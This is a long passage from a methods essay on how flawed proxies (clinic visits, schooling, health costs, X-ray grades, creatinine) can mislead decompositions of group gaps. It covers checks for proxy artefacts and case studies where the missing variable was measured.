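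The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that among people with a predicted 30% chance of belonging to a group, about 30% did belong to it. The error arose because occupation and the other features also predict income among people of the same race, so the estimate for race included some of what they contribute. An external measurement can thus be accurate about the missing variable and still mislead if it also carries other information about the outcome.

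Kurbucz got much better results with voter turnout among 464,700 people in one North Carolina county, using only the racial make-up of each surname. Labeling each person with the most likely race for their surname was right only 63% of the time, and labeling everyone "White" would have been right 55% of the time. Yet using the probabilities of each race instead of a single label gave turnout gaps of −0.520 standard deviations for Hispanic voters and −0.524 for Asian voters, relative to White voters in the same precinct. The gaps by self-reported race were −0.551 and −0.525. Using labels shrank both estimates by about a fifth. Both methods badly underestimated the small gap for Black voters, which was −0.011 with probabilities and −0.040 with labels, compared with −0.076 by self-reported race.

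A surname has little to do with whether someone votes once their race and precinct are known, whereas occupation has a great deal to do with income. This difference seems to matter more than how often a proxy predicts race correctly. An analyst choosing a measurement of illness should therefore consider what else affects the measurement as well as its accuracy.

### When flawed measurements agree

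A defender of measurement can accept all this and reply that several flawed measurements may be trustworthy together if their flaws have different causes. The French physicist Claude Pouillet had no reliable thermometer for extreme cold, so he used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of two metals. All of them gave about −40°C as the freezing point of mercury. Each relied on assumptions he couldn't prove, but errors in such different instruments were unlikely to match by accident.

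A more striking example, from Isaac's *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019), is the number of particles in a mole, a chemist's standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin worked it out from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used the electric charge on oil drops, and for him the same jiggling was a nuisance because it disturbed the drops. They got similar values. Isaac argues that such agreement is evidence of a stable feature of the world, because the methods assume different things. Chang is more cautious and holds that closeness to the truth can't serve as a test of progress, since nobody can check it directly.

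The clinic analyst doesn't need to settle that dispute. Suppose visits put group A 2 units of illness above group B, and the workplace blood test puts it only 0.5 above. The two shifts then differ by 1.5 units, so at least one must be 0.75 units or more in size. If both measures gave 2, the shifts would be equal, as with visits and prescriptions, but a long journey to the clinic couldn't cause both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that inaccurate measurements can also agree because they share a bias, so the analyst has to explain why visits and the blood test would not share one.

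People can also use a measurement to correct the standard they first checked it against. They came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched the sense of touch, and later trusted the readings over touch when the two disagreed. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. According to NYU's notes on *Inventing Temperature*, Chang compares it to using scratched glasses to see the scratches on them. At the clinic, the analyst could first compare the doctor's ratings with visits among people who live next door, for whom travel is no obstacle. If ratings and visits match for both groups there, she could use the ratings to look for missing visits among people who live further away.

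Later rounds can inherit an early mistake, however. Cronbach and Meehl write that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had misled the teachers. That is progress if the teachers' errors were random. But if teachers had underrated one group of children, a scale chosen for agreeing with them could underrate that group too, and psychologists who then used the scale to correct teachers would not notice the error.

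Analysts can therefore still be asked for outside data whose errors have different causes from those in visits, with a stated limit on the size of those errors, even though no record of illness is free of assumptions. Calling such data "only another proxy" overlooks that their errors may be much smaller. If visits are noise-free, an unknown shortfall of up to 2 means that the amount illness explains could lie anywhere in a 4-point range. If the analyst can show that the doctor's ratings favour neither group by more than a quarter of a unit, examining enough people would give an estimate within about half a point of the true figure.

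## Whether checks inside the dataset can expose a proxy artefact

An analyst who cannot arrange examinations can still look for a proxy artefact in the data she has. A proxy artefact is a finding that comes from how the proxy records the missing variable in each group, not from a difference in the missing variable. In the shifted count example, visits explain 80% of the gap only because people in group B make 2 fewer visits than equally ill people in group A.

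The exact, shifted and noisy counts give identical data on group, visits and scores, so any check that uses only those three columns gives the same result for all of them. Such a check can expose other faults, but to expose the shift the analyst needs another column, or a second setting in which the shift would be different.

### Swapping the reference group

The quickest check is to redo the decomposition with the other group's line. At the clinic both slopes are 2, so visits still explain 4 points. But if an extra visit were associated with 2 more points in group A and 1 fewer in group B, visits would explain 2 × 2 = 4 points with group A's line and −1 × 2 = −2 points with group B's. An analyst using group A's line would report that the difference in visits widens the gap, while one using group B's would report that it narrows the gap.

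Quintero and colleagues looked for such reversals in the records of intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in hospital, the groups were men and women, and the features were routine measurements from admission, such as heart rate, temperature and urine output. They built 139 subsets of the patients and ran the decomposition both ways on each subset, using five kinds of model. They then counted the subsets in which the explained or unexplained part changed sign.

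| Model | Subsets with a reversal, out of 139 | Subsets with a reversal significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a transformer pretrained to predict from tables) | 76 | 19 |

Reversals were far more common with the flexible models than with linear regression, so using a more powerful model does not solve the problem. However, most of the reversals were too small to distinguish from chance, and with linear regression the explained part itself changed sign in only 11 subsets. All the subsets come from one collection of patients, and Quintero and colleagues found that reversals were rare in US Census data on the labour force.

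One subset shows what a reversal would mean in practice. Among patients whose heart rate at admission was high but not extreme (between the 50th and 75th percentiles), the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With the model for women as the reference, the admission measurements explain 2.1 of those points, or 60%, and a doctor might investigate why men arrive in worse condition. With the model for men, they explain −0.7 points, as if men arrived in slightly better condition. The second figure has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true value could easily be zero or a little above it. It is safer to conclude that one choice gives a clear explanation and the other gives none. (The 3.5-point gap is not statistically significant either.)

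The reversal happens because the fitted lines for heart rate slope in opposite directions for men and women, as do the lines for several other measurements. Adding patients would not necessarily prevent the reversal. Quintero and colleagues prove that if the features are on a common scale and every slope is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, the explained part changes sign for half of all possible combinations of slopes, even with unlimited data. Real slopes are less random, since few things that raise men's risk of dying would lower women's. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions.

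A reversal is a useful warning about a proxy. Frequent visits could be a sign of illness in one group and of good care in the other, or they could stand for the same thing in both groups but that thing could affect the groups differently. The clinic analyst gets no warning, because a shift of 2 visits leaves both slopes at 2.

### Methods that find a difference where there is none

An analyst who doubts that the relationship between features and outcome is linear may use a more flexible decomposition, but then she has to check the method as well as the data. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, argue that if this relationship is the same in two populations, a decomposition should not attribute any of the gap to a difference in it. Two popular methods do not meet this requirement.

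Functional ANOVA splits a model's prediction into a constant, a term for each feature and terms for combinations of features. In the simplest example, the outcome is the sum of two features in both populations. The first feature averages 0 in one population and μ in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. Functional ANOVA centres each term on the population's own average, so the term for the first feature is x in one population and x − μ in the other. At the same x, the two terms differ by −μ. The method attributes this difference to the relationship between the feature and the outcome, although that relationship is the same in both populations.

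The constant changes by +μ, so the two errors cancel in the total, but they still mislead someone who reads the list feature by feature. If scores at the clinic were 2 × visits in both groups, the term for visits would be 2 × (visits − 6) in group A and 2 × (visits − 4) in group B. The list would show a 4-point difference in how visits relate to scores, even though both groups follow the same line.

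The other method, accumulated local effects, adds up the small changes in a prediction as a feature increases. When the outcome is the product of two features, its estimate of the first feature's effect depends on the average of the second, so a difference in that average looks like a difference in what the first feature does. Quintero and colleagues show that a decomposition avoids this error if its terms do not depend on how the features are distributed. They conjecture that any reasonable additive method whose terms do depend on the distribution will make the error.

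The analyst can test her own software by fitting one model to everybody, entering it as the model for both groups, and running the decomposition. Any difference in the relationship that appears in the output is false. This is a good test of the method and would have saved some people from a wrong explanation, but it doesn't show what a visit represents.

### Comparing slopes and testing invariance

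A difference between the two groups' slopes can be a sign that the proxy is noisier in one group. Suppose each unit of illness goes with 2.5 points in both groups, but the reliability of visits is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The analyst would then find a slope of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 in group A and 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 in group B, so an extra visit would go with half as many points in group B.

She would not know why, because the slope would also be 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 if visits were equally reliable in both groups but illness affected group B's scores half as much. The spread of visits might help her distinguish the two cases, since extra noise makes the counts vary more, but illness itself might vary more in group B. Quintero and colleagues suggest another possibility in the intensive-care data. When strong predictors such as chronic conditions or family history are missing, a population can have a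 high death rate but be less sensitive to the recorded measurements.

Psychologists have more formal tests of measurement invariance, the condition that the shifted count breaks. These tests normally need several measures of the same thing. The researcher fits a model in which one hidden quantity influences all the measures, and tests whether each measure is related to that quantity in the same way in every group. If a questionnaire item works differently in one country, it will stand out from the other items. But if every measure has the same shift, as visits and prescriptions might, the tests will miss it because no measure differs from the rest.

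The clinic has only one measure. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a test for this situation and acknowledges how little information is available. A single measure gives only two numbers for each group, a mean and a standard deviation, but four things could differ between groups: the average of the hidden quantity, its variance, the strength of its link to the measure, and the noise.

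Padgett's method places the answers to one survey question on a hidden scale and estimates where each country lies on it and how spread out its people are. A penalty pulls the countries' estimates together, and Padgett varies its strength to find countries that stay apart anyway. The suggested limit for a country's average is 0.255 standard deviations from the overall average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 60%. On a question about happiness, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey stayed outside the limit over a wide range of penalty strengths.

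People in Indonesia may be happier, or they may tend to give higher answers to such questions, and Padgett acknowledges that the method cannot separate the two. The spread of answers in India is also ambiguous, because the question may distinguish happy from unhappy people less well there, or people may vary more in how they answer. So the method detects differences in answers, which may or may not be failures of invariance. It could help a researcher with dozens of countries decide which to study more closely. At the clinic, it would show that group B makes fewer visits, which the analyst already knows. Padgett advises against using the method when several measures are available.

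### Outcomes that the proxy should not predict

A check can do more when it uses another column. A negative control tests for an association where there should be none. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, compares it to a placebo. If a headache pill works, people who take a dummy pill should improve less than people who take the real one. Similarly, researchers who study a new law often test for its "effect" in the years before it passed. If they find one, something other than the law is probably responsible.

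Suppose the dataset records how often people go to the town library, which is next door to the clinic. Illness should not send anyone to the library, but if distance keeps group B away from the clinic, it should keep them away from the library too. An analyst who finds that group B makes far fewer library trips has reason to suspect that distance has also shifted group B's count of clinic visits.

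She has to compare the groups to see it. In the shifted count, everyone in group B loses 2 visits, so visits and library trips may be unrelated within each group. If she adjusts for group, as a careful analyst normally would, she removes the difference she is looking for.

Neither result would be conclusive. Group B might make fewer library trips because its members prefer other pastimes. Equal numbers of trips would make distance an unlikely barrier, but a consultation fee or a rude receptionist could still keep people from the clinic without affecting their library trips. The check also depends on knowing, from outside the dataset, that illness doesn't affect library trips, and very ill people may well stay at home.

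Earlier outcomes can serve as controls too. If this year's visits stand for an illness that began this year, they should not predict scores from three years ago. If they predict the old scores just as well, visits probably stand for something that has lasted longer, perhaps a chronic condition or a low income. This check works within a group, so it can reveal a misinterpreted proxy that a comparison of group averages would miss.

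### Other places and other years

Repeating the decomposition in another year or town will expose a finding that depends on something peculiar to one year or place. Suppose group A's clinic starts recording telephone calls as visits, which raises group A's average from 6 to 7 while everyone's health and scores stay the same. If the slope is still 2, visits now explain 2 × (7 − 4) = 6 points of a 5-point gap. An analyst who sees the share explained jump from 80% to 120% in a single year will ask what changed at the clinic.

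Checking whether a pattern recurs will not expose an artefact whose cause persists. Farr's elevation rule for cholera held in two epidemics, although elevation was a proxy for water supply both times. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients would presumably have held at every hospital that sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

The analyst learns more from a place where the suspected artefact should disappear. Suppose both groups in a second town live close to the clinic, and illness is distributed as in the first town. If visits track illness exactly, group A should still average 6 visits and group B 4. If distance was causing group B to miss visits in the first town, both groups should now average 6, and visits should explain none of the 5-point gap. This second outcome would be the analyst's most informative result, even though it would not replicate her finding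 from the first town. The test's weak point is its assumption that illness is the same in both towns, which visits cannot confirm.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston proposes a formal test for predictive models, based on the idea of a negative control. It checks discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not capture something it isn't meant to measure. The user names at least one permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the real target, and an impermissible one, such as race. The model should predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

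The test first uses set-aside data to convert the model's score into a probability, separately for each outcome. For each person, it then calculates a loss, which measures how far each probability was from what happened, and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if it were interchangeable with the others. The model passes if the average is higher than 2.5 by more than chance would produce. The test judges this by repeatedly shuffling the outcome labels within each person. If the model does not pass, the sample may have been too small, and Coston calls that result inconclusive.

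Coston tried this on a model that uses admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%, so the model passed the check for gender. Race, which the data record only as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, so the model failed the check for race. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed it.

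The 91% result for race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93% of the students in the data are white. After calibration, a score that carries no information about race would give every student a 93% chance of being white, which is nearly right for 93% of them. The two grade outcomes divide students roughly in half, so a score with no information about grades would give every student about a 50% chance, which is far from the true outcome for all of them. Race would therefore rank first or second for 93% of students. Its average rank would be at most 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 4 = 2.14, so even a score with no information about race could not pass the check. Coston calibrates the scores to keep such imbalances from distorting the comparison, but the distortion remains after calibration.

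A measure that does not depend on group size gives better evidence about the first model. If we pick a white and a non-white student at random, the white student has the higher score 89% of the time. If we instead pick one student with first-year grades above the median and one with grades below it, the student with the better grades has the higher score only 63% of the time. So the model does separate students by race more sharply than by the grades it was built to predict. The second model's failure is much weaker evidence, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

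Even a sharp separation has more than one possible explanation. If unequal schooling left one group less prepared, a score that measured preparation accurately would predict race well. Coston accepts that a correlation with race is not a fault in itself, so the test compares outcomes with each other.

The second application was to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with data from Broward County in Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed for both. It failed by a wide margin for age, but fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the same imbalance probably contributed. For race the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that applied because Coston was testing two hypotheses. If race had been the only hypothesis, the score would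 have passed under the usual limit of 0.05.

Passing the test would not have settled much, because re-arrest is itself a proxy for crime, and its errors depend on the group. The police never learn of many crimes, and they arrest members of some groups more often than members of others who offend at the same rate. A score could therefore predict re-arrest better than race does and still predict crime poorly. Coston says the test does not address this, and adds that the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

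The same problem arises in the clinic example. If the dataset records sick days and car ownership, the analyst could test whether visits predict sick days better than car ownership. In the shifted count, visits follow illness perfectly within each group, so visits could easily pass a test on group B alone even though the 2 missing visits account for all 4 of the points that visits explain.

### Watching a coefficient move

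Auditors often suspect that a variable is predictive because it is associated with a protected attribute such as race. A common check is to run the regression without the attribute, then add it and see whether the variable's coefficient changes.

In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator proposed requiring this check of life insurers that use outside data such as credit scores or home ownership. Under the draft rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, insurers would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from names and addresses, then test for gaps in approvals and premiums. They could control for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a gap was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums, the insurer would have to run two regressions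 with all its variables, one with estimated race and one without. If an outside variable's coefficient showed "any difference" between the two, the variable would count as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer would have to fix the problem.

Colorado has not put the draft into force. The regulator released it for informal comment on 28 September 2023, and the life insurers' trade body responded with its own version in June 2024, according to law firm Willkie's briefing *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) confirmed that the Division had not adopted any testing rule and excused life insurers from describing such tests in that year's reports. The Division still had no testing rule when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, and by then the waiver also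 covered car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rule Colorado has adopted, Regulation 10-1-1, covers governance and risk management.

The clinic numbers show what makes a coefficient move. With groups of equal size, the slope on visits is 2.25 without group membership and 2 with it. The difference follows from a standard formula:

slope without group − slope with group = c × k.

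Here c, the difference in scores between the groups among people with equal visits, is 1 point. The other factor, k, is how much the share of people in group A rises with each extra visit, along the best-fitting straight line. It is 0.25, so the product is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Under the wording of the Colorado draft, visits would be unfairly discriminatory.

That verdict would be hard to defend for the noisy count. Noise that is the same for everyone produces the whole 1-point difference between the groups at equal visits, so the coefficient moves only because visits are an imprecise measure and one group is sicker.

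The opposite error, in which the check misses an artefact, is worse. Suppose the gap were 4 points instead of 5, so that people with equal visits had equal scores in both groups. Then c is 0, the slope is 2 with or without group membership, and visits explain 100% of the gap. Because the slope doesn't change, the check gives its most reassuring result. But if group B makes 2 fewer visits at equal illness, the groups are equally ill, so illness explains none of the gap, and equally ill people in the two groups differ by the full 4 points.

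Auditors have also miscalculated the uncertainty of the movement. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for the cost of claims in each area, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of an area's residents were non-white. The usual formula treats the two coefficients as if they came from separate studies, but they come from the same quotes and so tend to err in the same direction. The estimate of the difference between them is therefore far more precise than the formula implies.

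The corrected formula reduced standard errors by 92% on average and raised the number of insurers with a statistically significant change in the coefficient from none to all 34. At Farmers Automobile, for example, the coefficient moved by 22.2%, which is 1.07 standard errors from zero under the usual formula and 12.59 under the corrected one.

Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if the coefficient also moves by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgement. Sixteen insurers exceeded it. The Colorado draft sets no minimum, so a car insurer under the same wording would fail if the coefficient moved at all, even though adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little.

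The corrected formula shows that the coefficients did move, but the reason is still unknown. The claims figures are an imprecise measure of each insurer's risk because they are averages for 2012–2014, while the quotes are from 2017. As at the clinic, this imprecision alone could move the coefficient if average risk differs between the two kinds of area. The insurers may also use legitimate factors missing from the data. Estimating race from names and addresses would add further errors.

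### What a pass is worth

The case with the 4-point gap would also pass most of the other checks. Its slopes are equal, so the result is the same whichever group is used as the reference. The results would also be the same every year as long as group B's clinic was hard to reach. Only the library or the second town could help the analyst notice the artefact, and only if distance was the barrier.

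Coston adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have caught the flaw if it existed. Checks that use only group, visits and scores cannot meet that standard for a shift, so passing any number of them adds no credibility to the claim that the difference in illness is real. The library comparison adds some credibility, to the extent that the analyst can argue that a real barrier would have shown up there.

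A failed check can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. If group A's extra visits disappear in a town where everyone lives near the clinic, and nobody can show that illness differs between the towns, there is strong reason to doubt that illness explains 80% of the gap in the first town. The analyst should first ask whether a correct explanation could have failed the same check, as it does when noise alone moves a coefficient. If not, she should withdraw the claim, even if she doesn't know whether distance, cost or something else kept group B away. If every check passes, she can report that visits explain 80% of the gap and that she found no sign of an artefact, but she still has no grounds for writing "illness" in place of "visits".

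## What happened when the missing variable was measured

An analyst who had to remove the word "illness" from her finding could restore it by measuring illness. Researchers have measured the missing variable, or something close to it, in four disputes about differences between Black and white Americans.

### Test scores and wages

Economists who studied the racial gap in wages long used years of schooling as a proxy for skill. After adjusting for schooling and similar features, most studies attributed at least a third to a half of the gap to current discrimination by employers. Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, argued that schooling was a noisy and shifted proxy. It was noisy because it measures time in class rather than learning. It was shifted because Black pupils had lower average test scores than white pupils in the same grade,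 so the same years of schooling corresponded to different average levels of skill.

Neal and Johnson used a national survey whose members had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) in 1980. The AFQT is a set of reading and mathematics tests that the US military uses to screen recruits. They kept only people born after 1961, who were 18 or younger when they took the test. Few of them had started full-time work or college, so employers had had little chance to influence their scores directly. The wage data were from 1990 and 1991.

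Black men earned about 22% less than white men, a gap of 0.244 on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for schooling reduced the gap to 0.196, explaining 20% of it. Adjusting for the AFQT score instead reduced it to 0.072, or about 7%, explaining 70%. Among women, adjusting for schooling reduced the gap from 0.185 to 0.155. After adjusting for the score, Black women earned slightly more than white women, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

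The arithmetic is the same as at the clinic. Among men, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with log wages 0.172 higher, and the average Black score was about one standard deviation below the average white score. Multiplying the two gives about 0.172, which is how much the gap shrank.

These figures leave out men without jobs, and Black men were more likely to be jobless. When Neal and Johnson included those men by assigning them a very low wage and compared medians, the gap was 0.352 before adjusting for the score and 0.134 after. The score still explained over 60% of the gap, but the unexplained part was nearly twice as large as when jobless men were left out.

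All of this depends on whether the test measures skill equally well in both groups. Neal and Johnson relied on a National Academy of Sciences study of 23 military jobs, in which assessors watched people do the work. The assessors split a Marine rifleman's job, for example, into 15 tasks, split each task into small steps, and marked each step as done or not done. The same regression line predicted performance from test scores about equally well for both groups. If anything, it slightly overpredicted the performance of Black recruits.

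This is better evidence than exists for most proxies, but it doesn't prove that the test has no shift. Noise alone would make a test overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance, while understating Black recruits' skill would make it underpredict theirs, so the two errors could cancel. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, the lines would coincide if the test understated Black recruits' skill by a fifth of the difference in average scores. A much larger shift would have shown up as underprediction. The study also covered only people the military had accepted, partly based on this test.

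### What the score measures, and what else to adjust for

Rodgers and Spriggs (1996), in *What Does the AFQT Really Measure*, doubted that the score was an unbiased predictor of wages. They found that the verbal parts of the test predicted Black workers' wages while the mathematics part hardly did, and that the reverse was true for white workers. Neal and Johnson had found no significant racial difference in how wages rose with the overall score, but the overall score can hide differences between the verbal and mathematics parts.

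Rodgers and Spriggs then built a replacement score. They estimated how white people's scores depended on family background, school quality and psychological characteristics, and used that relationship to score everyone. Adjusting for the new score had very little effect on the racial wage gap. This result is hard to interpret. If Black children learned less than white children with the same recorded background, perhaps because of something the survey missed, the new score would remove that real difference along with the bias.

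The AFQT is also not a measure of inborn ability, and Neal and Johnson did not treat it as one. Differences in family background accounted for about a third of the racial gap in scores. *Schooling and the AFQT* compares people whose birthdays fell close to the cutoff dates for starting school and finds that additional schooling had large effects on the scores of racial minorities.

Lang and Manove (2011) raise a different objection in *Education and Labor Market Discrimination*. They accept the score but argue that analysts should also adjust for schooling, because Black people get more schooling than white people with the same score. In the 2009 version of their article, they put the difference at 1.17 years for men. Using later wages from the same survey, they found a gap in log wages of 0.36 among men of the same age. Adjusting for the score reduced the gap to 0.09, and adjusting for schooling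 as well raised it to 0.15. Each year of schooling went with about 0.06 more in log wages, so 1.17 additional years should have been worth about 0.07, close to the 0.06 by which the gap grew.

They give an example of how the score alone could mislead. Suppose employers pay every Black worker what they would pay an equally able white worker with one year less of schooling, and Black workers respond by staying in school one year longer. People with equal scores then earn equal wages, and the score explains the whole gap even though every employer discriminates.

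Neal and Johnson decided against adding schooling because people choose how long to stay in school partly based on the wages they expect, and because years of schooling are a poor measure of skill. When they did add it, in several ways, their estimates for men ranged from 0.054 to 0.093, close to the original 0.072. Lang and Manove looked for evidence that worse schools explained the discrepancy in their own results and found none. However, their theory predicts that Black men earn more than white men with the same score at most levels of ability, and the data contradict this.

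The missing variable may itself be partly a result of discrimination. Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov (2003), in *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors*, note the criticism that minority children and their parents may invest less in skill before the test because they don't expect fair rewards. Neal and Johnson replied that a higher score raised wages about as much for Black workers as for white ones. Lang and Manove answer that this proves little, because people who invest until more effort isn't worthwhile would end up with similar marginal returns anyway.

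Newer data have reopened the question. *The Distinct Trajectories of Black and White Students with Identical Achievement* (Arenberg, Neller and Verma, 2025) followed about 85,000 Black and 303,000 white pupils from Texas schools into work. In their late twenties, Black adults earned nearly $10,000 a year less than white adults with the same mathematics scores, a difference equal to about 60% of the overall gap. Almost all of this difference was among men.

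This doesn't directly contradict the 70% figure. Neal and Johnson studied the hourly wages of people with jobs, whereas the Texas figures are annual earnings that count spells of unemployment as zero, and unemployment accounts for about half of the $10,000. The tests, generations and places also differ. But it would be unwise to quote the 70% as a fact about how much skill explains today.

### Health costs and health need

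Many American health systems use a risk score to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They assume that patients with the same score have the same need, so if one group gets fewer places, it appears that fewer of its members are very ill. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested this explanation for a widely used score that predicts a patient's health costs. Jacobs and Wallach later used this proxy for need as an example of a flawed measurement.

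The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital. For the outside measurement, they used the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's record, backed up by laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

| Average per patient per year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Health costs | $8,442 | $7,540 |
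| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |

Black patients appeared to need 12% more care when need was judged by costs, but they had 58% more chronic conditions. The last row is the closest real counterpart to the clinic example. An analyst who used outpatient visits to measure illness would have concluded that white patients were sicker.

The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated fairer enrollment by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

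The score had roughly passed a common check for bias, which tests whether people with the same score have the same outcome regardless of group. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs well, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This difference corresponds to group B's shortfall in visits at equal illness, and the check could not detect it because it only compared predicted costs with actual costs.

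Some of the $1,801 difference might arise because patients with the same number of conditions can have different conditions. Comparing patients with the same specific conditions reduced the difference to $1,144. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons for the remaining difference, including transport, demands at work, discrimination and mistrust of doctors, but their data do not separate these.

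The count of conditions is also a proxy, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients had worse access to doctors, as is likely, their records would miss more illness, and the true difference in health would be larger than the measured one. The laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, also showed worse health among Black patients at the same score, including more severe diabetes and anaemia.

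It is harder to say whether "need" should mean illness at all. The programmes exist to help people who would benefit, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure the benefit, but they trained new models on the same records to show how much the choice of target matters. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it found that a score combining predicted health with predicted costs reduced the bias by 84%.

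### Knee pain and X-rays

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain on average than white patients, even when a radiologist gives their X-rays the same severity grade. Attributing the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress or poorer treatment, assumes that the grade is a good record of the damage inside the joint. But the standard grading scale was developed in the 1950s with white British patients.

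In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from X-ray images alone. Radiologists' grades explained 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions explained 43%. Both measures used the same patients and X-rays, so the additional 34% of the gap had seemed to come from outside the knee only because of how people scored the images.

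However, the network doesn't measure joint damage independently of pain. It was trained to predict pain, which is the outcome, so it could have used anything in an image that is correlated with pain, including details that might reveal who the patient is or where the X-ray was taken. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated the danger by training networks on knee X-rays from the same research project to predict, better than chance, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

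The 43% figure is therefore good evidence that the images contain information about pain that the standard grades miss, but weaker evidence that this information reflects damage to the knee. Radiologists could help determine whether it does by identifying what the network responds to. A separate measurement of the joint, made without reference to pain, would help more.

### Creatinine and kidney function

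Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter. High creatinine suggests poor filtration. But in the studies behind the standard equations, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others whose kidneys filtered equally well. The equations therefore adjusted for race, and a version from 2009 raised the estimate for Black patients by 16%. The usual justification was that Black people have more muscle. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant waiting list.

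If muscle were the whole reason, measuring it would make the adjustment for race unnecessary. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, with data on 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease. The data included direct measurements of filtration to compare with the estimates, as well as body composition and the amount of creatinine in participants' urine over 24 hours.

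An equation that used creatinine but not race underestimated the filtration rate of Black participants by a median of 4.0 units (millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size). With race included, the error was 1.1 units. Replacing race with body composition and urinary creatinine did not eliminate the error. When Hsu and colleagues replaced creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle, the error was only 0.3 units without race.

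The measurements counted against the claim that muscle explains the difference, although they didn't rule out a contribution. Body composition is hard to measure, and adjusting for a noisy measure of muscle would remove only part of muscle's effect, just as adjusting for one year's income removed only part of the effect of family resources in Rothstein and Wozny's work. Urinary creatinine is a more direct guide to how much creatinine the body produces, so the gap that remained after adjusting for it is stronger evidence against that claim. Researchers still don't know why creatinine levels differ.

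Kidney specialists have changed their practice without waiting for an answer. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new creatinine equation without race and wider use of cystatin C. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, reported that the new creatinine equation underestimated filtration by a median of 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. An equation that used both substances was more accurate, and its errors differed less between the groups. Inflammation, obesity and smoking can affect cystatin C, but its flaws are mostly different from creatinine's.

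### Why the four cases came out differently

Measuring the missing variable strengthened the original explanation in some cases and weakened it in others. In the wage case, a better measure of skill made skill look more important than it had when schooling was the proxy. In the knee case, a better reading of the X-rays increased the share of the difference explained by the condition of the knee. In the health-cost case, groups with equal scores were not equally ill, and using outpatient visits as the proxy would have reversed the direction of the difference. In the kidney case, measuring muscle left much of the difference unexplained.

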